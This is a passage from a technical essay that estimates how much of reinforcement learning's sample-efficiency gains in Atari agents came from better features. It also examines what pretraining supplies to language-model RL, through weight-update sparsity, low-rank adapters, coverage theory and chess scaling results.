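The three changes' shares of the median gain, all calculated this way, add up to about 134%, so they can't be treated as separate parts of the total. The changes depend on each other, because searching with a bad model is of little use however well the agent handles rewards and old experience. The consistency loss's share therefore includes gains that also needed the other changes. The scores also come from only three training runs per game, which the work on statistical reliability suggests is far too few for a precise median.

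It is also unclear whether the consistency loss mainly improved features. The EfficientZero paper compares two frozen agents, one trained with the loss and one without, by training a decoder to redraw the screen from their internal states. The decoder could redraw the current screen well for both agents. From predicted future states, it could redraw the basic scene only for the agent trained with the loss. A good picture doesn't prove that features are useful for play, but this result suggests that the loss helped most with predicting the results of actions. A language model with excellent features for the text it is given might still be poor at predicting what its actions would lead to.

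### What changed between SPR and BBF

BBF reached a similar score without searching through a model. It descends from SPR by way of SR-SPR, which added periodic resets, so all three agents use self-prediction. Their scores show how far performance rose while the main auxiliary loss stayed in place. *Bigger, Better, Faster* reports these interquartile means on Atari 100k:

| Agent | Interquartile mean | Main difference |
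|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 18.3% | Rainbow with settings for scarce data |
| SPR | 33.7% | Adds augmentation and self-prediction |
| SR-SPR | 63.1% | Adds resets and many more updates |
| BBF | 104.5% | Adds a larger network, stronger resets, changing schedules and weight decay |

Augmentation and self-prediction, added in the step from Data-Efficient Rainbow to SPR, multiplied the score by 1.8. The steps from SPR to BBF multiplied it by a further 3.1. On a logarithmic scale, augmentation and self-prediction therefore account for about 35% of the total rise, or 47% when calculated from the same agents' median scores.

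The later changes mostly let the agent learn more from the same amount of play. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, while BBF updates its network eight times per decision. Normally this would make a network overfit its early experience, so BBF partly resets the network every 40,000 updates, or about every 5,000 decisions. The final layers return to random values, and the image-processing layers move halfway towards random values. The agent keeps its stored experience and quickly learns from it again.

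The agent benefits from having its features damaged often, which suggests that poor features were not its main limitation. Schwarzer and colleagues found that moving the image-processing layers 50% of the way to random values worked better than the 20% that SR-SPR used. One explanation is that the agent can rebuild good features from its stored screens with more computation, while a network that has settled into early mistakes is harder to correct.

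BBF also changes how it assigns credit during the first 10,000 updates after each reset. Its targets initially add up ten real rewards, which spreads information quickly but tends to lead to less accurate value estimates, so it gradually reduces the number to three. Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. This increases the weight of a reward 100 decisions away from about 5% of its value to about 74%, so the agent learns about the near future before the distant one. Both schedules did better than fixed values.

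The larger network is harder to classify. BBF replaces DQN's three-layer image encoder with a 15-layer one and makes each layer four times as wide. This surely affects the features, but when Schwarzer and colleagues widened SR-SPR's network, its performance collapsed. BBF could use the extra capacity because of its other changes, including weight decay, which keeps weights small, and a slowly changing copy of the network for computing targets. The gain from size therefore depended on several methods.

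Removing self-prediction from the finished agent, BBF, substantially reduced its performance, as did removing resets. Schwarzer and colleagues note that the self-prediction result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, though Li and colleagues didn't test prediction over several steps. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) compares six variants of SPR's loss and finds that its details significantly affect performance, which also has consequences for SR-SPR and BBF. A single figure for self-supervision would hide these differences.

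The BBF experiments also compare agents by the number of samples they needed, which is closer to Dorner's definition. BBF reached a human-level interquartile mean with a fifth of the samples that SR-SPR needed, and with at most a sixteenth of those that DQN, Rainbow or IQN, a later distributional agent, needed. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of five is 58% of a factor of 16, so up to 58% of the saving over those three agents came after self-prediction was in place. The rest is shared among augmentation, self-prediction, the first version of resets and the extra updates.

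Tuning to the benchmark doesn't seem to explain BBF's results. Schwarzer and colleagues tested its components on 29 Atari games outside the usual 26, and each component still brought a large improvement. On both sets of games, BBF with 100,000 decisions per game roughly matched DQN with 500 times as much data.

More recent work has found further gains in value estimation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their estimates to reduce noise. With two updates per decision, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, using about eight times the computation. A single network of similar total size scored 72%. The ensemble's score is below the 104.5% that BBF reaches with eight updates per decision, but Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to improve with more updates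 too. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because there were only five runs per game.

Newer agents don't always beat BBF on this benchmark. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes a Q-learning agent that scored 17 in Breakout and 35 in Bank Heist after 100,000 decisions, while BBF scored about 371 and 733. The Q-learning agent did slightly better than BBF in Alien. Feigenbaum and colleagues list EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3, which both learn a model of the environment, among the strong recent alternatives.

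### The answer depends on the amount of data

Any single figure for the share of the gain due to better features assumes that a method helps about as much at every data budget. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues against a closely related assumption. It found that the algorithms that did best with 200 million frames often did badly with 100,000 decisions, although researchers had used them as the main baselines for low-data work.

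On Atari 100k, the dueling agent reached a median score of 23.0%, compared with 9.4% and 5.3% for the distributional agents C51 and IQN, and 4.8% for plain DQN. The distributional agents were ahead when data was plentiful. The low-data result is less clear on the mean score, where C51 got 31.1% and the dueling agent 29.2%. But IQN did badly on both measures compared with the simpler dueling agent, so a method that helps when data is plentiful doesn't necessarily help when it is scarce.

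Korkmaz explains the reversal with a theoretical result for a simplified setting in which values are linear in a fixed set of d features. There, an agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not playing optimally from the start, grows over K episodes roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I\,K$$

where I measures how badly the features fit the problem. The first term is the price of learning d parameters. The second is the price of errors that no amount of data can remove.

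After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 4,200 for a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and about 10,100 for a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After a million episodes, it gives about 326,000 for the small model and 110,000 for the large one. Lower is better, so the example shows how a richer model can do worse at first but much better later, though the formula leaves out constants and applies to a much simpler learner than a deep network.

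Korkmaz also uses the dueling agent to question DrQ's results. The DrQ paper reported an 82% improvement over Data-Efficient Rainbow, but DrQ uses the dueling architecture itself, and it beat a plain dueling agent with the same settings by only 11%. A later reproduction of DrQ scored lower than the dueling agent. These results weaken the case that augmentation brought a large gain on Atari, but they don't affect the gain it brought to Rainbow in the SPR experiments.

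Most of Korkmaz's evidence concerns agents that win with large budgets and lose with small ones. The reverse case matters more here, because CURL, DrQ and SPR were all low-data methods. Schwarzer and colleagues provide some evidence that low-data gains don't always last with more play. They let SPR, SR-SPR and BBF play for a million decisions instead of 100,000. SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, and the advantage SR-SPR had gained from resets faded by the end. BBF stayed ahead and matched the level Rainbow reached after 20 million decisions.

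This probably applies to features as well. Over 900 hours of play, an agent can eventually learn from reward alone much of what extra training signals help it learn in the first two. The share of the gain due to features should therefore be highest on benchmarks with little play, like the one that produced the 500-fold figure.

### A range for premise 2

Based on the low-data evidence, better features account for between a third and three-quarters of the logarithmic gain. The three-quarters figure comes from EfficientZero and is too high, because it includes gains from a better predictive model and gains that needed several changes at once. Two-thirds is a more reasonable upper limit, and it is close to what the walker tasks imply.

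The lower limit on the share of the gain from better features should fall when the comparison starts with DQN, as the 500-fold claim does. Korkmaz's median for DQN on Atari 100k is 4.8%. BBF's is 91.7%, a 19-fold rise. The step from Data-Efficient Rainbow to SPR contributes a factor of 2.1, about a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This calculation is only a guide, because it mixes results from different code and uses score ratios as a stand-in for sample savings. It also leaves out any improvement in features from distributional learning or larger networks, so a quarter is a sensible lower limit.

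Better features therefore plausibly account for between a quarter and two-thirds of the game-era gain, with a central guess of a little under half. This range is a judgement from uneven evidence and has no statistical confidence level. Premise 2 is true if "much" means a large minority or a modest majority, but the evidence doesn't support "nearly all".

If the share applies to the 500-fold saving, a share of a quarter leaves a factor of about 106 for everything other than features, and a share of two-thirds leaves a factor of about 8. Even an 8-fold gain is large. Concluding that little remains for language models to gain would also require showing that they already have the benefits of frequent updates, resets, better value estimates and learned models, or that they can't use them.

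## What pretraining supplies: features that need little change

If better features produced between a quarter and two-thirds of the game-era gain, language models can repeat that part of the gain only if their own features are still poor. According to Premise 3, they are already good. One way to test this is to measure how much RL changes a pretrained model's weights. If the features a task needs were missing, RL would have to build them, which should require large changes.

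### Prediction before any reward

For each token in its pretraining text, a language model's loss is

$$-\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability that the model had given it. If that probability was one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it was 1/1024, the loss is 10 bits. Suppose the text says that a train covers 120 km in two hours, so its speed is a certain number. To give "60" a high probability, the network has to encode the two quantities and the relation between them.

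Like the auxiliary losses of UNREAL and SPR, pretraining gives the network an error to learn from without any reward. It needs no safeguard like SPR's target encoder, because its targets are tokens that people have already written, and the model can't change them to make its task easier.

Language models also train on far more data than game agents do. An Atari 100k agent makes 100,000 decisions per game, while leading language models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. With that much text, the overfitting that data augmentation reduced in game agents should be a much smaller problem. The text also contains competent solutions to many problems, whereas Shelhamer and colleagues had only screens from random play when they pretrained a game encoder.

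### How many weights RL changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. The figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero was 86.0%, even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. They also repeated one RL run, on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math, and froze every weight that the original run had left unchanged. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the model from the original run scored 69.8%.

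These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. With a much smaller threshold, the unchanged share of one Mistral model falls from 80.8% to 52.5%, though for DeepSeekMath it hardly changes.

Rounding can also hide small weight changes. Most models run on weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012. Training usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy and rounds it before each use. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight might have to move in the same direction for 20 steps before its rounded value changes.

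In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the rounded and precise copies of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's weights during GRPO. At each step, 0.6% of the rounded weights changed, compared with 99.5% of the precise ones.

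Losing these updates can be harmful. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes a run on logic puzzles in which rounding left the model that generated the rollouts almost unchanged for about 20 steps. So when few weights change, the pretrained features may already be good, or rounding may have wasted some of the training.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that depends less on rounding. It compared the input directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, and the strength of that amplification, before and after training. RL left both almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning shifted them much more. One comparison used two copies of Qwen3-14B, one trained each way, that performed similarly in mathematics, so the difference doesn't just come from RL having taught the model less.

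Mukherjee and colleagues think RL changes so few of a model's weights mainly because the model learns from text close to what it would write anyway. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same, even though this training was supervised. Preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. This explanation supports premise 3, but it also limits the evidence. Because RL can only reinforce what the model already manages to write, tasks that need features the model lacks may never produce an update to measure.

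### A low-rank update

A layer in a language model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains 16,777,216 weights. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. γ is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter has 8,192 × r trained parameters, which at rank 1 is one for every 2,048 weights in W.

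At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the new output is

$$W'x = Wx + \gamma\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The adapter measures how strongly one pattern, a, is present in the input and adds that much of another pattern, b, to the output. This can connect existing features in a new way, but it has little capacity to build new ones.

Thinking Machines used RL to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH dataset. Rank-1 adapters across the network, with 3 million parameters in total, reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on more difficult problems, the learning curves for different ranks and for full training were nearly identical.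 Restricting the update therefore did not noticeably change the number of rollouts needed.

Small adapters also work on a much smaller model. *Tina* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with LoRA and a GRPO-style algorithm, and reports results competitive with other RL models built on the same base.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates from ordinary RL have over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with the LoRA experiments, because scattered changes give a matrix high rank even if most of them are useless. The LoRA experiments test how much of the change the task needs, which the rank of an unrestricted update doesn't measure.

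### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, works within the two strongest directions of each weight matrix. It trains a short list of numbers v, which set how much of several fixed random matrices $P_i$ to mix in:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

U, Σ and V come from the original weights and stay frozen. Many layers can share the same v, so the whole model might have only 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes.

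Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with only 13 trained parameters. Morris and colleagues give its starting score as 76%, which would make the gain 15 points, but their results table lists 76.0% for the 3B model and 88.2% for the 7B model before this training. By the table's figure, the gain is less than four points. The result on harder tests is more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the 7B model's score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight.

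How far this generalises is less clear, even among Qwen models. These are average scores on the same six benchmarks:

| Model | Before RL | About 200 parameters | About 100,000 parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

Training about 200 parameters gives the 7B Instruct model 87% of the gain from full training, but gives the Math model, which had the most to gain from RL, only 29%. The Instruct model had already been through instruction tuning, so its starting point reflects more than pretraining. The percentages are approximate because the scores before RL and after full training come from another research group.

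Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improve with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar math problems. The claim that training a dozen parameters is enough therefore applies mostly to Qwen models on mathematics. Llama results also give good support to the weaker claim that a few million are enough.

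### Small updates may just reflect how little reward teaches

Thinking Machines had expected RL to need little capacity, for a reason that has nothing to do with features. The model writes its own answer, so the text of the answer contains no news about what earns reward. Only the advantage does. If G is the policy-gradient update and R the unknown reward function, then

$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

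Under this bound, the information an update carries about the reward can't exceed the entropy of the advantage, a measure of how unpredictable the advantage is. For a right-or-wrong reward, the limit is at most about one bit per rollout. It is about 0.8 bits when a quarter of the answers are right and zero when none are.

Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits, one per answer. Even a rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many parameters. At the same rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining on ten trillion tokens, at a typical loss of about one bit per token, offers up to two million times as much, although much of that is noise or detail that no task needs.

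So policy-gradient RL should produce small updates whether or not better features would help. This makes small updates weaker evidence that the pretrained features are good, but they are still evidence. If a few hundred thousand bits can turn a mediocre mathematics model into a good one, most of what the better model needed must have been there at the start. We can't infer from this how much further the model would get if it could learn new features from each rollout. Thinking Machines note that an algorithm that also learns to predict its observations might extract far more information.

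### Does a strong start also replace PPO's machinery?

Besides supplying features, pretraining might allow a simpler RL algorithm. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that it makes much of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) unnecessary. PPO came from RL on games and simulated robots, and it was the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences. It uses a critic to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out.

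The final reward is a noisy measure of any one token's value, since a good token may come before a mistake. PPO uses the critic's estimates to reduce this variance, but the critic's errors introduce bias. The setting λ controls the trade-off. At λ = 0, PPO judges a token by how much the critic's estimate rises after it, and at λ = 1, by the reward the answer eventually received, minus a baseline.

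A policy with random weights spreads its probability over a huge number of tokens, so its updates can be very noisy, while a pretrained policy concentrates on a few plausible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected the noise to be low enough that reducing it wasn't worth the added bias. In their tests with Llama-7B models on dialogue data, λ = 1, which avoids this bias but doesn't reduce the noise, gave the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as λ decreased. PPO also clips updates that would change the policy too much, but clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that can treat the whole answer as one action, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets.

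Later practice has mostly been consistent with their view. Miahi and Belilovsky call GRPO, which has no critic, the dominant algorithm for reasoning models, and Thinking Machines used a similarly simple method. Both methods still reduce variance by using group averages to do part of what a critic would do, but this requires extra rollouts. Miahi and Belilovsky also found that training could still become unstable when they raised GRPO's learning rate above about 0.000005.

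Some of the gains that game agents made outside feature learning came from better value estimates. If language models don't need those estimates, fewer of the gains can be repeated than setting aside feature learning alone would suggest. But Ahmadian and colleagues tested only dialogue and summaries, and one reward at the end of a short reply is an easy case. Their explanation also relies more on a concentrated starting policy than on good features.

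### Game networks that lose the ability to learn

Early experience can also harm networks trained from scratch. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and then updated its network 100,000 times on them. Normal training then resumed, but the agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps. Researchers call this kind of decline "loss of plasticity".

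Nikishin and colleagues took another agent, which was failing because it updated nine times per step, and gave its stored experience to a copy with fresh random weights. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data weren't the problem. This helps explain why resets work. Resetting only SPR's last layer raised its interquartile mean on Atari 100k from 38.0% to 47.8%.

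A language model is probably less prone to this failure because it starts RL with features learned from far more varied data, and RL changes its weights only slightly. It also learns mainly from fresh rollouts. If developers reused those rollouts as heavily as BBF reuses its stored experience, overfitting might return, and they couldn't reset large parts of the network to fix it without destroying the features learned in pretraining.

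### Longer training and other domains

Longer RL seems to change more of a model's weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting point. In the three trained only on mathematics or only on code, 45% to 54% of the weights stayed the same. In the two from a long-running project, with over 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, 36% to 38% stayed the same. The longer runs also covered more subjects, so it isn't clear whether the length or the variety of training made the difference. However, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the unchanged share level off at around 80% in one run, and Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest directions stayed stable even in the long training.

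Zhu and colleagues found the same stability outside mathematics. In agents trained for web research, software engineering and online shopping, the strongest directions again rotated only slightly. All of these agents worked with text and started from Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the study of models that handle images to future work.

Evidence also suggests that small updates stop being enough when a model has a lot to learn. According to Thinking Machines, researchers agree that LoRA falls behind full training on very large datasets like those used in pretraining. Learning a domain that needs new features might be more like training on those datasets than like training on another set of mathematics problems.

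Premise 3 is therefore well supported for mathematics in text models, plausible for code and text-based agents, and much less certain for images or unfamiliar domains. But RL still needs many attempts even with good features. In the 13-parameter experiment on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems three times, sampling four answers per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 rollouts. The finished update holds 208 bits. Even if accuracy levelled off well before the end, the model needed many attempts to find a very small change. The number of attempts must therefore depend mostly on what the model tried and how training judged it.

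## What pretraining supplies: a starting policy that sometimes succeeds

RL can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, so a model learns much faster if pretraining has made good answers reasonably likely. Researchers call the probability that a starting policy gives to good answers its coverage. Simple arithmetic for GRPO shows why coverage so strongly affects how many rollouts RL needs.

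### How often a group of answers carries a signal

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and GRPO samples G answers. The group carries a signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers, which happens with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate p | Probability that a group carries a signal | Average number of answers per useful group |
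|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000008 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 104 |

Most of the reduction in sampling comes from raising the success rate from near zero. Going from one in a million to 2% cuts the number of answers needed per useful group almost 19,000-fold, and going from 2% to 25% cuts it another sixfold. The number rises again for questions that the model nearly always gets right, so developers have to supply harder questions as the model improves.

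1 − (1−p)^G is also pass@G, the probability that at least one of G answers is correct. A weak model rarely gets all eight answers right, so its share of useful groups is almost the same as its pass@8. The average success rate is less informative because success varies between questions. Suppose a model solves 4% of questions half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but only about 4% of its groups are useful, compared with 15% if every question had a 2% chance of being solved.

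At a 2% success rate, 73% of groups of 64 carry a signal, but each useful group takes 88 answers instead of 54. The larger group does give a more accurate estimate of each advantage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 on a model with 1 billion weights, using 10,000 easy questions and 10,000 hard ones, which the model had answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. Both group sizes reached similar peak accuracy. Groups of 64 got there with fewer questions, but groups of 5 needed much less computation, especially on the hard questions. Since most of the computation goes into writing and learning from answers, the small groups probably needed fewer rollouts too.

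### The starting policy as a prior

Developers often penalise the trained policy π for moving away from the starting policy π₀. RL then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where x is the question and y the answer. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse RL with this objective. The policy that maximises it is

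$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward takes the place of the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior. An answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Two correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so if a clumsy proof was more likely than an elegant one before training, it still is afterward.

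Take a model that solves a question 2% of the time. Its odds of a right answer are 1 to 49. A success rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which are 441 times as high. The reward multiplies the odds by exp(1/β), so the optimum reaches 90% when β is about 0.16. The divergence from the starting policy is then

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.02} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

or about 4.6 bits. If the model had started at one in a million, reaching 90% would take about 12.1 nats. That is less than four times as far, although the model would need almost 19,000 times as many answers to get its first useful group. The distance grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the search for a right answer grows with 1/p itself. A low success rate is expensive because right answers are hard to find, and much less because the policy then has further to move. This fits the 13-parameter experiment, where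 a tiny change to the weights still took up to 90,000 rollouts.

In practice the penalty is usually weak. Bansal and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both set β to 0.001, so exp(1/β) has more than 400 digits. The optimum is then almost exactly the starting policy restricted to right answers, whether p began at 2% or one in a million. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the formula applies only roughly, but the penalty is still unlikely to be what keeps such a model from solving more questions, and a limited supply of rollouts is a better explanation.

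### What theory says about coverage

Foster and colleagues measure coverage by the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer to any question:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

A low value means good coverage. In the example above, the factor is 0.9/0.02 = 45, close to the 50 answers the model has to write on average to get one right.

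Their analysis separates the number of answers a model writes from the number a checker grades. Common methods such as online DPO, which trains on comparisons between the model's own answers, sample from the current policy and wait for something good to turn up. Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration. The number of graded answers it needs is at least of the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$$

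where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. An algorithm called XPO avoids this cost by adding a bonus that encourages novel answers. It needs about d²/ε² graded answers, where d is the number of features and ε is how far from optimal the result may be. Coverage doesn't appear in that formula at all.

So an RL algorithm can, in principle, learn from few graded answers even if the starting policy is poor. But Foster and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that samples from the model, or even from updated versions of the policy, must generate a number of answers at least on the order of the same minimum. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the best possible on both counts. It uses the starting model to narrow the search and sends few answers for grading, and its running time grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient.

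How much this matters depends on whether writing answers or grading them takes more resources. In RLVR, a program can often grade an answer with far less compute than the model uses to write it, so poor coverage still requires a lot of compute. If each grade takes an expert's time or a slow formal proof check, active exploration could save a lot of time even with a poor starting policy.

The theory simplifies by treating the features as fixed and letting RL learn only how to weight them. This is more realistic than it sounds, because RL changes pretrained models so little. The coefficient also describes the worst case over all questions, but in a real run, practice on easier questions can raise the success rate on harder ones, so a model may never have to write a million answers to the hardest question.

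Foster and colleagues show that exploring one step at a time can also reduce the computation needed, under stronger assumptions. Suppose the best policy makes each of the 100 tokens in an answer 10% more likely than the starting policy does. The whole answer is then about 13,800 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times more likely. A method that only samples whole answers has to overcome that entire factor, whereas searching token by token involves a factor of only 1.1 at each step.

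It is less obvious why pretraining should produce good coverage, since its loss measures the prediction of text and ignores whether answers are right. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this with a finer measure, the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here π is the distribution of good answers and π̂ is the pretrained model. If π assigns a proof probability 0.1 and the model assigns it 0.001, the ratio is 100, so the proof counts as missing for N = 50 but not for N = 1,000. The profile is the share of good answers that are missing, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best one. For GRPO, they write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

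Chen and colleagues also find that pretraining loss can be misleading. A simple bound suggests that reaching an error of ε with Best-of-N takes about exp(KL/ε) answers, where KL is the model's divergence from its training data over a whole answer. With a divergence of 5 nats and ε = 0.5, that is about 22,000 answers. An answer twice as long might have a divergence of 10 nats, which raises the number to about 485 million. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew with length, but coverage didn't get worse.

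For example, suppose one in a thousand training answers uses an unusual method, and the model sees only 500 answers. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 uses that method, in which case a model that fits them exactly gives the method a probability of zero. The divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, even though the model has missed only 0.1% of good answers. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that next-token prediction can reach good coverage before it reaches a low loss. In the graph task, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from.

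All of this assumes that the pretraining data contains good answers to begin with.

### RL on early checkpoints

Bansal and colleagues tested how much pretraining a model needs before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of which were high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They ran GRPO on these checkpoints without SFT, sampling 32 answers per question.

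After pretraining on only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K questions on a single attempt. RL raised this to about 18%. A common rule of thumb is 20 pretraining tokens per weight, or 20 billion for this model, so RL helped long before pretraining would normally end. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Bansal and colleagues gave the model eight worked examples in its prompt before RL and none afterward. Part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to follow the task without examples.

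The 18% also comes from favourable runs. With some random seeds, checkpoints from before 10 billion tokens failed to improve. Bansal and colleagues show one such failure, in which the reward on validation questions never rose above 10% and came from a small bonus for putting the answer in the right format. The bonus can create differences within a group even when every answer is wrong, so a model with poor coverage can keep receiving updates and learn the format without learning the mathematics. The failure could not be detected from the reward on training questions, which looked almost the same in good and bad runs.

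From 10 billion tokens onward, the seeds mattered less. RL alone then did about as well on GSM8K as SFT followed by RL, even though with RL the model had to find its own solutions, whereas SFT gave it a worked solution to each question. When Bansal and colleagues used all the solutions in their dataset, about 23 per question, SFT regained an advantage and beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32. Varied solutions written by humans or machines can therefore extend coverage in ways that the model's own attempts do not.

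On the harder MATH problems, RL alone was less effective and trailed SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion weights, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens, scored higher both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller model had. Keeping the model at 1 billion weights and adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning made the gain from RL substantially larger.

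The extra data was also the remedy that needed less computation. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the larger model took about 3.3 times as much as the smaller one with its extra data. But the added tokens included over a billion from worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so pretraining partly served as SFT by showing the model the kind of answer it would later need to find. One would expect this result if coverage of the particular task matters more than general ability, although the experiment doesn't separate the two.

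Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. The group arithmetic gives a reason to expect this, since a weak model's pass@k is close to the share of groups it can learn from.

### Fitted numbers from chess

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues allow a more precise estimate of what pretraining contributes. They start from human games, whereas AlphaZero learned from self-play alone. The main analysis covers 36 RL runs on networks of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights, with groups of eight answers.

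Pretraining loss on unseen human games was a very good predictor of puzzle-solving after RL. The rank correlation had a strength of 0.93 after a small amount of RL computation and 0.99 after a large amount. The fitted law is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{10^{20}}$$

where R is the share of medium-hard puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the computation spent on RL. The first term gives the score when C is 10²⁰ operations. Its fitted form is

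$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

This gives a score of about 14% at a loss of 0.55 and about 24% at a loss of 0.50. So a small improvement in predicting human moves goes with a large improvement in solving puzzles after the same amount of RL.

The second term, g, is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in RL computation. It grew about linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one network size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times as many weights raised it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

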